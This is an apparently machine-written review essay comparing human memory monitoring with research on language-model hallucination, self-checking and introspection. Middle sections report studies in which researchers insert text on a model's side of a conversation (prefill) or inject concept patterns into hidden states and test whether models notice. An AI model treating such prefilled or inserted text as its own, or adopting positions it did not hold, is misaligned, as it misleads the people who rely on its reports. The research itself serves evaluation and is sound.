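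The researchers then looked for signs of failure that did not depend on length. They recorded the hidden state $h_t$ at the end of each user message and calculated how it had changed since the previous one, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. They compared successive changes with

$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the hidden state kept moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it reversed. The average was lower for failed attempts in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.03 to 0.15. Failed attempts thus involved more reversals, even though the researchers compared them turn by turn. These differences are small relative to the possible range of 2, and the researchers did not test whether reversals also accompany errors in recalling facts.

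Reasoning length has other weaknesses as a sign of error. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models write too much about simple problems, which would make some easy, correct answers look doubtful. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes how a model can make an error and then reinforce it while reflecting. Longer reasoning might then make the model more confident in its mistake, much as rehearsal made witnesses more confident in false memories.

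### Whether the model uses these signals

Probability, entropy and agreement all measure competition among answers. The settling layer measures it less directly, by how early one answer overtakes the rest. Like retrieval fluency, these measures can flag an answer that barely beats several rivals, but they miss a false answer that has no strong rival. This weakness matters most for associated hallucinations, because the association that produces the wrong answer can also make it probable and consistent.

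Human fluency has a wider range of causes. Clear print or a recent encounter can make a word easier to process even when no rival answer is involved. People can also discount that ease if they know where it came from, as Jacoby and Whitehouse's participants did when they could read the prime. The measures in models include no such correction. A high probability can come from good evidence in training or from a misleading sentence in the context, and the measures don't distinguish between the two.

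A model's probabilities determine which word it produces, but that does not mean it monitors them. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 0.35 and every other word has less than 0.2. A model that always produces the most probable word will answer "Chicago", just as it would if the probability were 0.95. When producing later words, the model can use some of the hidden states that led to this choice, so it could in principle detect that the lead was narrow and add a warning.

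Agreement among samples is harder for a model to use because each session runs without access to the others, so the researcher or program that collects the answers does the monitoring. A model could use the trace of semantic entropy in its hidden states during a single attempt, but reading this trace with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Written reasoning is different because the model processes it again while producing the answer, so a hedge or an abandoned answer in the reasoning can affect what follows. A model could therefore use its own hesitations much as a person might, but researchers would need to alter or remove those passages to show that it did.

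Liang and colleagues used the signals they had found to control the model's reasoning, but a program outside the model did the monitoring. It tracked reversals in the hidden state and whether the states were spreading out or converging, and it triggered extra reasoning when failure seemed likely. On the customer-service tasks, the success rate rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, while the number of tokens fell by 11.2%.

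In people, too, the process that retrieves a memory may differ from the one that creates a feeling about it. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* (Schwartz and Cleary, 2025) gives the example of a word on the tip of one's tongue. The person can't retrieve the word because they can't access its form, but the feeling that it is close can come from the familiarity of the question or from related information. A model's expressions of doubt could likewise depend on something other than competition among answers. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, for example, refusals depended on a feature that responded to unfamiliar names.

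Researchers could adapt Jacoby and Whitehouse's method to find out. They could raise the internal score for "Chicago" without adding evidence for it, and check whether the model became less likely to refuse or qualify its answer. They could then produce a similar increase by mentioning Chicago in an obviously irrelevant sentence. A model that discounted the increase only in the second case would behave like the people who had seen the prime.

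## Knowing where a memory came from

Jacoby and Whitehouse's participants were source monitoring when they attributed how easily they read a word to the prime. People make the same kind of judgment when they try to work out whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, describe judging where a memory came from as an inference. A memory usually carries no label identifying its source, so people go by its features and by their beliefs about what memories from different sources are like. Johnson and Raye introduced the idea in 1981 for reality monitoring, or telling memories of real events from memories of one's own thoughts. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the thinking that produced them, such as the effort of forming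 an image. In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the account to sources of every kind.

These features are imperfect evidence, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People usually judge a memory quickly, by how it seems, but they can also reason about it. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week and reject the memory, a form of recall-to-reject.

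In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested reality monitoring with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The 45 participants saw or heard either the whole pair or only its first word, and supplied the second word themselves if it was missing. They then said the pair aloud or in their heads. Later, given the first word again, they judged whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never studied the pair. They judged the source more accurately if they had spoken aloud. When they confused the sources, they more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

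One explanation for this bias is that people expect to remember the effort of producing a word, so they attribute a word to someone else if they recall none. The reasoning resembles the distinctiveness heuristic, but here the missing detail leads people to accept a false memory. A related lure such as "sleep" comes to mind with almost no effort, so it may seem to have come from the list.

### Comparing contexts

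Some recall models include a source check that runs before a person says a word. In a 2015 model by Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, a list of numbers represents the current mental context, which drifts gradually as the person studies and recalls words. Each studied word becomes linked to the context in which it occurred. When a word comes to mind, it brings back its own context, $c^{\text{IN}}$, and the model compares this with the current context, $c$:

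$$u = c^{\text{IN}} \cdot c$$

Both lists have length 1, so $u$ is their cosine similarity. The model reports the word only if $u$ exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, the model would report a word from the current list with a similarity of 0.8, and would retrieve but not report a word from the previous list with a similarity of 0.3.

This check works best for rejecting words from the wrong list. Johnson and Mitchell suggest that people falsely remember hearing "needle" because they thought of it while hearing "thread", "haystack" and "sharp". Remembering a word that came to mind during the list would bring back the list's context, so the word could pass the check. To reject it, a person would also need to remember that they had only thought of the word.

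### Recognising one's own words

A chat model has an advantage over people because conversation markers label each message as the user's or the model's. If the conversation is still in context, the model could look up the source of a word.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six Gemma and Llama models could tell where a word had come from. For each word pair, drawn from DRM lists, the model either copied a second word the user supplied or produced one itself, and later judged which it had done. When the question came straight after each pair, the models recognised all of their own words. When the test came after all the pairs, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones.

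Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38.5% and 76.3%. If a hit means claiming one of its own words and a false alarm means claiming one of the user's, these averages give

$$d' = z(0.385) - z(0.237) \approx -0.29 + 0.72 = 0.43$$

Most of the models had a d′ near 0, but Llama 3.3 70B reached about 2.0 in the shorter version of the test. One version of Gemma attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

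Ranjan and colleagues compare the advantage for supplied words to the richer sensory detail of real events in human memory. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "the user", since most of them could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. The researchers also left the software's limit on conversation length at its default. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the models may no longer have had the early words in context. The models are well behind the current best, so the result mainly warns against assuming that a model will use the labels.

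The labels are wrong if someone else has written text on the model's side of the conversation. Researchers often insert such text to see how a model continues from it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise it. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They inserted text favouring one option and later asked the model whether all the words attributed to it were its own.

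Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on where they appeared. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. Its accuracy on altered and unaltered conversations averaged 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful instructions, it flagged 95% of insertions into its reasoning, but warning models in advance also led them to deny writing more of their own text.

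Models could also return to their usual preference without flagging anything. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did only one of the two.

| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it but kept its position | Dropped its position without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier message | 4% | 28% |

The rates of flagging and reverting were almost uncorrelated across all the models (0.08). A model that reverts may simply be answering the question as it always does. Models also rarely flagged a foreign message without being asked. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models only to continue altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the alteration.

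### Style, surprise and past states

A person who finds an old unsigned letter may decide from the phrasing that they didn't write it, even with no memory of it. Models could recognise inserted text in the same way, and much of Wang and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation. Anthropic's models flagged inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, but this had little consistent effect on whether they reverted, which depended mostly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

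Some models also claimed successful coding work as their own more readily than failed work, which would make sense if they judged the text by its quality. Opus 4.6 denied doing nearly all the coding work, including most of its own successes. In another test, it separated original messages from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80. But all 14 models saw the same conversations, so the original messages were not their own either. The test measured whether a model could spot a message that did not belong, which a careful reader could also do.

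In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. When he asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually replied that it was an accident. When he also added a pattern representing "bread" to the hidden states before the inserted answer, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Style cannot explain this change because the text stayed the same.

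A model could judge the word by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by comparing "bread" with what it had been about to say, which its earlier hidden states partly record. Lindsey argues that the models rely at least partly on these states, because changing them changed the models' judgment. Adding the pattern after the inserted word, while the model was reading the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect.

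Surprise could still affect the judgment. The pattern might make the whole conversation seem to be about bread, and the word would then fit without the model checking any intention. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy the original sentence, so the pattern had not simply replaced what it read. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the judgment depends on past states, but it does not establish that those states include an intention to say a particular word.

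Either version resembles the context comparison in human recall, because the model checks a word against a state that came before it. Garrison and colleagues describe a similar proposal for human actions, in which the brain predicts the sensation a movement will cause and treats a match as a sign that the movement was its own. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads might make the comparison in a model, but he did not identify them.

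### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey used the same kind of pattern to test whether models notice a change to their hidden states when no inserted word gives it away. He made each pattern by asking a model to talk about a word, recording the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracting the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{word}} = h_{\text{word}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

In one experiment, a researcher told Claude models that he might inject a "thought", added a concept's activation pattern to their hidden states, and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. The Claude models that Anthropic had released made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not lead Opus 4.1 to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general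 bias toward agreeing does not explain the result.

Models could also distinguish an injected concept from the text they were reading. Lindsey added a pattern for an unrelated word while a model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models succeeded at both tasks much more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. This is close to reality monitoring, although a person has to separate thoughts from perceptions after both have become memories.

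When Lindsey asked models whether they detected an injected concept, the injection continued while they answered, so they might have been responding to a current disturbance. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first exchange of a fixed conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only from the stored states of the first exchange.

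By default, the model almost always answered "no". The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After the model had read a document about how models might access their earlier states, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Even when the final answer was "no", an observer could detect a "yes" signal by translating the model's hidden states into words. The signal strengthened about three quarters of the way through the model and faded in the last few layers.

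The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt, and the same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. The injection might also have made the Qwen model less certain in general. It barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Random patterns of the same size had almost no effect, though. The hidden states also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected (up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits), which random noise would not produce.

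Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models notice a disturbance without detecting what it is about. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4% to 54% of trials but named the right concept on only 1% to 14%. Llama reported an injection on 4% to 32% of trials and named the right concept on 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

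The wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, more of their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald also made the injected word appear as the model's previous reply. At one layer this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6% to 24%, but reports of an injection rose by no more than 11 points at any layer. The model seems to have used different processes to detect the injection and to guess its content.

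This does not quite contradict the Qwen result with nine concepts. An injected concept makes related words more likely, so it could help a model pick the right item from a list without recognising it as the injected one. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection themselves, and they found that the model named the concept far less often when they stopped injecting before the reply began.

Their controls show that some of the reports are unreliable. At many layers, an injected Qwen model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where reports about itself were clearly more common, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It detected injections more often than that, so bias does not explain all of those detections.

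In experiments that make people decide at set times, they can similarly recognise an old item before they can tell whether they saw or imagined it. There is a wider dispute about whether the models' reports amount to introspection, but even a vague sense that something is wrong could prompt a person or a model to check an answer.

However, such a signal might not respond to a false recollection. An injected concept disturbs the model's normal processing, but the link between Obama and Chicago is part of that processing, so a model that could detect every injection might still not detect anything unusual about "Chicago".

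### Context or training

For a language model, the most practical question about source is whether an answer came from the text it was given or from its training. A model that confused the two might present its own guess as something the user's document states.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) tested whether four models' internal activity showed where an answer came from. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, then asked a question about the same fact. They labelled each answer by whether it matched the statement or the model's own earlier answer. Probes of the internal activity identified the source with up to 87% accuracy on types of fact they had not seen in training. Probes of the activity at the first word, which came before the false information, did no better than guessing.

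In this experiment the sources always disagreed, so the probes might have been detecting how the model resolves a conflict. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by making only one source available at a time. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could produce a particular name without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

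The best probes scored between 0.95 and 0.96 on three models, using a measure that balances performance on the two sources and gives 1 for perfect classification. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clues but not enough to explain the result. Brink and colleagues then checked for shortcuts:

- **Irrelevant text.** When a model knew the answer and the passage was about something else, a probe classified 92% of the answers as recalled. It was therefore doing more than detecting that a passage was present.
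- **Both sources available.** When a model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe classified 87% of the answers as read. It was therefore doing more than detecting that the model knew the fact.
- **A misleading match.** When the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage, a simple probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and that of a more complex one to 54%. Both had relied partly on repeated words, and the complex probe had relied on them more.

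Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. The risk of error rose by up to about 70% when a model needed to recall the answer but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when it needed to read the answer but relied on its training. A warning based on the source could therefore catch some mistakes, but models also made many errors when they used the right source. The answer "Chicago" would be one of these, because a probe could correctly report that it came from training.

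These probes also cannot identify where in the training text a model learned something. A person may remember that a story came from a tabloid and doubt it for that reason. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether models use this kind of information about a claim in the prompt. They told models either that grass "is definitely purple" or that an unverified rumour described it as purple, then asked for its colour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the confident claim about 90% of the time and the rumour about 14%.

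The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that represented the claim's authority. They then swapped the values along it between matched prompts, giving the rumour the internal authority of the confident claim and vice versa. The combined effect of the two swaps was 68% of the original difference in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Each swap could have closed the whole gap, so a complete exchange would have scored 200%. The average swap in Qwen therefore closed about a third of the gap. Random directions had almost no effect, so the models' choices depended partly on this signal.

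A signal can be easy to read without having this influence. In tests on two sets of facts, one about states and one about countries, a direction learned from one set separated high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Yet changing the hidden states along that direction at any single layer barely affected which source the model followed. The swaps with the purple grass had covered eight layers, so the single-layer test may have missed an influence spread across several.

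## Asking a model to check its own answer

A model can also check an answer in writing, by answering further questions about it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give an example in which ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. A separate question about her birthplace produced the answer "Chicago", which rules out New York. This is the closest models come to recall-to-reject.

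Asking a model to check its answer can help because judging an answer may be easier than producing one, and because a new question can bring out a fact that the first did not. But the model still relies on the same memory, stored in its weights. If the link between Obama and Chicago is strong enough to make the model give Chicago as his birthplace, it may also make the model answer "yes" when asked whether he was born there. The second answer would then add little independent evidence.

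### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as recalled only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

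GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models when they came out in 2025, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions were in the original direction and 74% when the questions were reversed. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the originals, so the models could evidently recognise some answers that they could not produce.

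This means a check could work, but rejecting its own mistake is probably harder for a model than choosing from a list, because the mistake is the answer its memory favoured. The wrong options in this test were plausible alternatives of the same type as the right answer.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues turned the check into a procedure with four steps, all carried out by the same model without a search engine:

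1. Write a draft answer.
2. Write questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions, preferably without the draft in view.
4. Revise the draft in light of the answers.

The tests mainly used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023. In one, the model had to list people in a given profession who were born in a given city. The table shows the average number of right and wrong names per list.

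| Method | Right names | Wrong names | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Checks answered with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Checks answered together, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Checks answered one by one, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Hiding the draft helped because the model tended to repeat mistakes that were in its prompt. The best version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones.

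The procedure lost less correct information when the model wrote biographies. The share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography therefore had roughly half as many false facts and almost as many true ones. Much of the gain came from an extra step in which the model explicitly compared each new answer with the draft. Without that step, the share rose only to 63.7%.

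Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This gap may partly reflect the direction of recall, not just the difference between producing and judging an answer. To write the list, the model has to start from a city and recall people born there, while to answer a checking question it only has to recall a given person's birthplace, and biographies usually present the fact in that order.

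Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions on a harder set of lists, where 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. A yes/no question such as "Was she born in New York?" supplies a birthplace that the model can accept, whereas "Where was she born?" makes it retrieve one. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with a proposed fact whether or not it was true.

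### How much a check is worth

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them false, and a check catches 60% of the false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. If strong associations caused the false answers, the same check might catch only 20% of them.

| Result | Check catches 60% of false answers | Check catches 20% of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers kept | 12 | 24 |
| True answers kept | 63 | 63 |
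| Error rate among answers kept | 12 of 75, or 16% | 24 of 87, or about 28% |
| True answers among those rejected | 7 of 25, or 28% | 7 of 13, or about 54% |

In the second case, the check barely improves on the original error rate of 30%, and more than half of the answers it rejects are true. In general, if $e$ is the original error rate, $c$ the share of false answers caught and $w$ the share of true answers wrongly rejected, the error rate among the answers kept is

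$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-w)}$$

When $c$ equals $w$, this is $e$, so a check that rejects true and false answers equally often does not change the error rate. Running the first check twice would reduce the error rate from 16% to about 8% if the two results were independent, but the second run would change nothing if the same association determined both results.

Some trained models do about as well as the hypothetical check that catches 60%. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question, write and answer a checking question, answer the original question again, and decline if the two answers conflicted. They excluded false answers from the text the models learned to reproduce, to avoid teaching them the mistakes.

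On trivia questions, asking Gemma 2 9B to check its own answers cut its wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions. The model declined 4.8% of questions that it had previously answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B improved less. Its wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 10.1%, and it declined 6.1% of questions that it had previously answered correctly.

For Gemma, the trained written check was only slightly better than sampling several answers and declining when they disagreed, a method that left 11.3% wrong. The check was much better for the small Qwen2.5 3B, whose correct answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8% with sampling but only to 50.0% with the check. These results combine all kinds of error, so the check may still be weak against strong associations. Researchers could test whether the decision to decline depends on the check by replacing the model's answer to the checking question and seeing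 whether it still declines.

A stricter check would remove more errors, but it would also discard more correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

### Defending a wrong answer

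Checking is harder once a model has started to justify its answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. When that answer was wrong, they went on to generate false claims to support it.

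When Zhang and colleagues asked models separately about the false claims they had made to support their answers, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For instance, GPT-4 said that New Hampshire had once had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale, but in a new session it correctly said that Hale had attended Bowdoin. The researchers call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

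The researchers tested only false claims, so the recognition rates have no matching false alarm rate, and a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Two of the three sets of questions also depended more on reasoning than on recalling facts. But the Hale example shows that the model could retrieve the right college and had not used it.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association, in which a wrong answer already in the text strengthens the link to further wrong answers. Asking the models to reason before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of those about primes. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining mistakes involved claims that it could reject when asked about them separately.

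More recent results suggest that snowballing remains a problem as models grow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model was still more accurate. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The ratios imply rates of about 50% and 80%, respectively, after an unsupported claim.

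Chakrabarti found evidence that earlier text contributes to such clusters of errors, although difficult topics could also produce them. Using a stronger model to adjust word choices between two false claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. Semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was also about 30% lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a run, which made it a weaker warning of the later errors.

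### Reviewing without outside help

A model that can reject its mistakes in a new session may still fail to correct them when asked to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that such reviews often lowered accuracy. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

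Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore didn't have to do the hard part of the task, which is to avoid changing an answer that is already right. The wording of the request also mattered. One round of review lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on common-sense questions from 84.0% to 81.5% with one prompt and to 74.5% with another. Asking a model to look for problems can make it more likely to reject any answer without making it better at identifying wrong ones.

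Some apparent self-correction may come from producing more answers. When Huang and colleagues had copies of a model debate maths problems, accuracy was 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 88.2% when they took the most common of nine separate answers.

Models also respond differently to an error depending on whose text it appears in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured the difference as

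$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own text}}{\text{share corrected in the user's text}}$$

The blind spot is the percentage drop in a model's correction rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that corrected 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length. In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states that distinguished the user's errors from the model's own. Shifting the hidden states for the model's own error towards the user's side made the model correct it more often, so the conversation labels evidently affect checking as well as judgments of source.

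Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to how rarely people correct themselves in ordinary training conversations. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The inserted errors were mostly in arithmetic and logic, and the models had not made them. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They therefore had the knowledge to correct at least that share. But the low rate also suggests that presenting a model's error as someone else's is usually not enough for the model to catch it, as we would expect if the same faulty memory produced both the answer and the judgment.

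### Models that check themselves unprompted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes corrections that nobody requested. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

Reasoning also improves recall. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of facts that did not seem to be stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning switched on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. It also succeeded without reasoning when the researchers supplied the first nine names.

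These gains can occur without the model detecting an error in its first answer. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation, without any written check.

Related facts can also mislead the model if it gets them wrong. On the same questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact checked in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Difficult questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

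In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned about factual questions. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not consistently reduce false answers. GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers on one test rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

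Much of the change came from how willing the models were to answer. On that test, 95% of the new errors from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, were on questions it had declined to answer after shorter reasoning. In one case, it suggested that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but 93% of the errors it avoided became "I don't know" and few became correct answers.

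Zhao and colleagues argue that there is a limit to what reasoning can add. If $A$ is the true answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, $M$ is the trained model and $Y$ is what the model writes, then

$$I(A;Y) \leq I(A;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its text cannot contain more information about the fact than its weights do. This is compatible with the gains in recall, because a first answer may use much less than the weights contain. It does mean that no amount of checking from memory can recover a birthplace that the model never learned.

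Rechecking can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it, often after confusing one person or thing with another. The effect of reasoning depends on the task, even when the evidence is in the model's context. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what a text directly showed from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%.

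### Checks that use a search engine

A model that searches the web can find a fact it never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds retrieved documents to Chain-of-Verification because a model checking from memory alone may confirm a wrong answer. When Dhuliawala and colleagues had models write biographies, a system with search was more accurate about very rare facts than Llama checking its own answers, but Llama was more accurate about common ones.

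Apparent self-checking can also rely on search to judge which facts are correct. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy on one test from 27.9% to 31.3%, but they used a model with web search to decide which facts were correct.

These checks are useful, but they are not metamemory, because they are more like looking in a diary than noticing that a memory seems wrong. A person's decision to open the diary can still depend on metamemory, and Yona and colleagues argue that models likewise need to detect their own uncertainty to know when to search and how far to trust the result. A model that searches only when it is uncertain may never look up Obama's birthplace if it is highly confident in the wrong answer, "Chicago".

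## Measuring confidence as memory researchers do

People rely on judgments of their own memory to make many choices, such as whether to look something up. A student deciding whether they will remember a fact without more study makes what psychologists call a judgment of learning. Someone who can't recall a name relies on a feeling of knowing to decide whether to keep trying, and a quiz contestant relies on retrospective confidence to decide how far to trust an answer. Psychologists test each kind of judgment by comparing it with how well the person's memory performs, and some researchers now test language models in similar ways.

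### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall a name may still feel sure that they know it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate this feeling is. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they could not recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it, and then tried to pick it from a list. The two experiments had only 22 and 16 participants, but their judgments predicted fairly accurately what they would recognise.

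Hart proposed that the mind has a monitor that can detect whether an answer is in memory before the search for it begins. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, argues that no such monitor exists. In his accessibility account, people start searching and judge whether they know the answer by how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly tell whether this information is correct, so wrong information also strengthens their feeling of knowing.

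In an experiment in Koriat (1993), *How Do We Know That We Know?*, people studied a string of four letters, such as BKRN, did another task, and then recalled as many of the letters as they could. The more letters they recalled, the surer they were that they would recognise the string, even when the letters were wrong and so made recognition less likely. This feeling of knowing correlated 0.55 with later recognition, and the number of letters recalled correlated 0.58, so the feeling predicted recognition no better than a simple count. It was still useful, because 90% of the letters people recalled were correct.

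The feeling of knowing should therefore fail when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with questions that most people answer wrongly, such as the capital of Australia. On ordinary questions, the feeling correlated with recognition at 0.50 in one experiment and 0.31 in another. On the misleading questions, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.18. For the misleading questions that produced the strongest feelings, people estimated that they had about a 90% chance of picking the right answer from four options, but they picked it about 35% of the time.

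A rival explanation is that people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question is. They can make this judgment faster than they can retrieve the answer, and seeing parts of a question in advance strengthens the feeling of knowing without improving recall. Koriat accepts that familiarity contributes, because a familiar question encourages a longer search, which brings more fragments to mind. The known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma fit the familiarity account better, since they respond to the name before the model extracts the requested fact.

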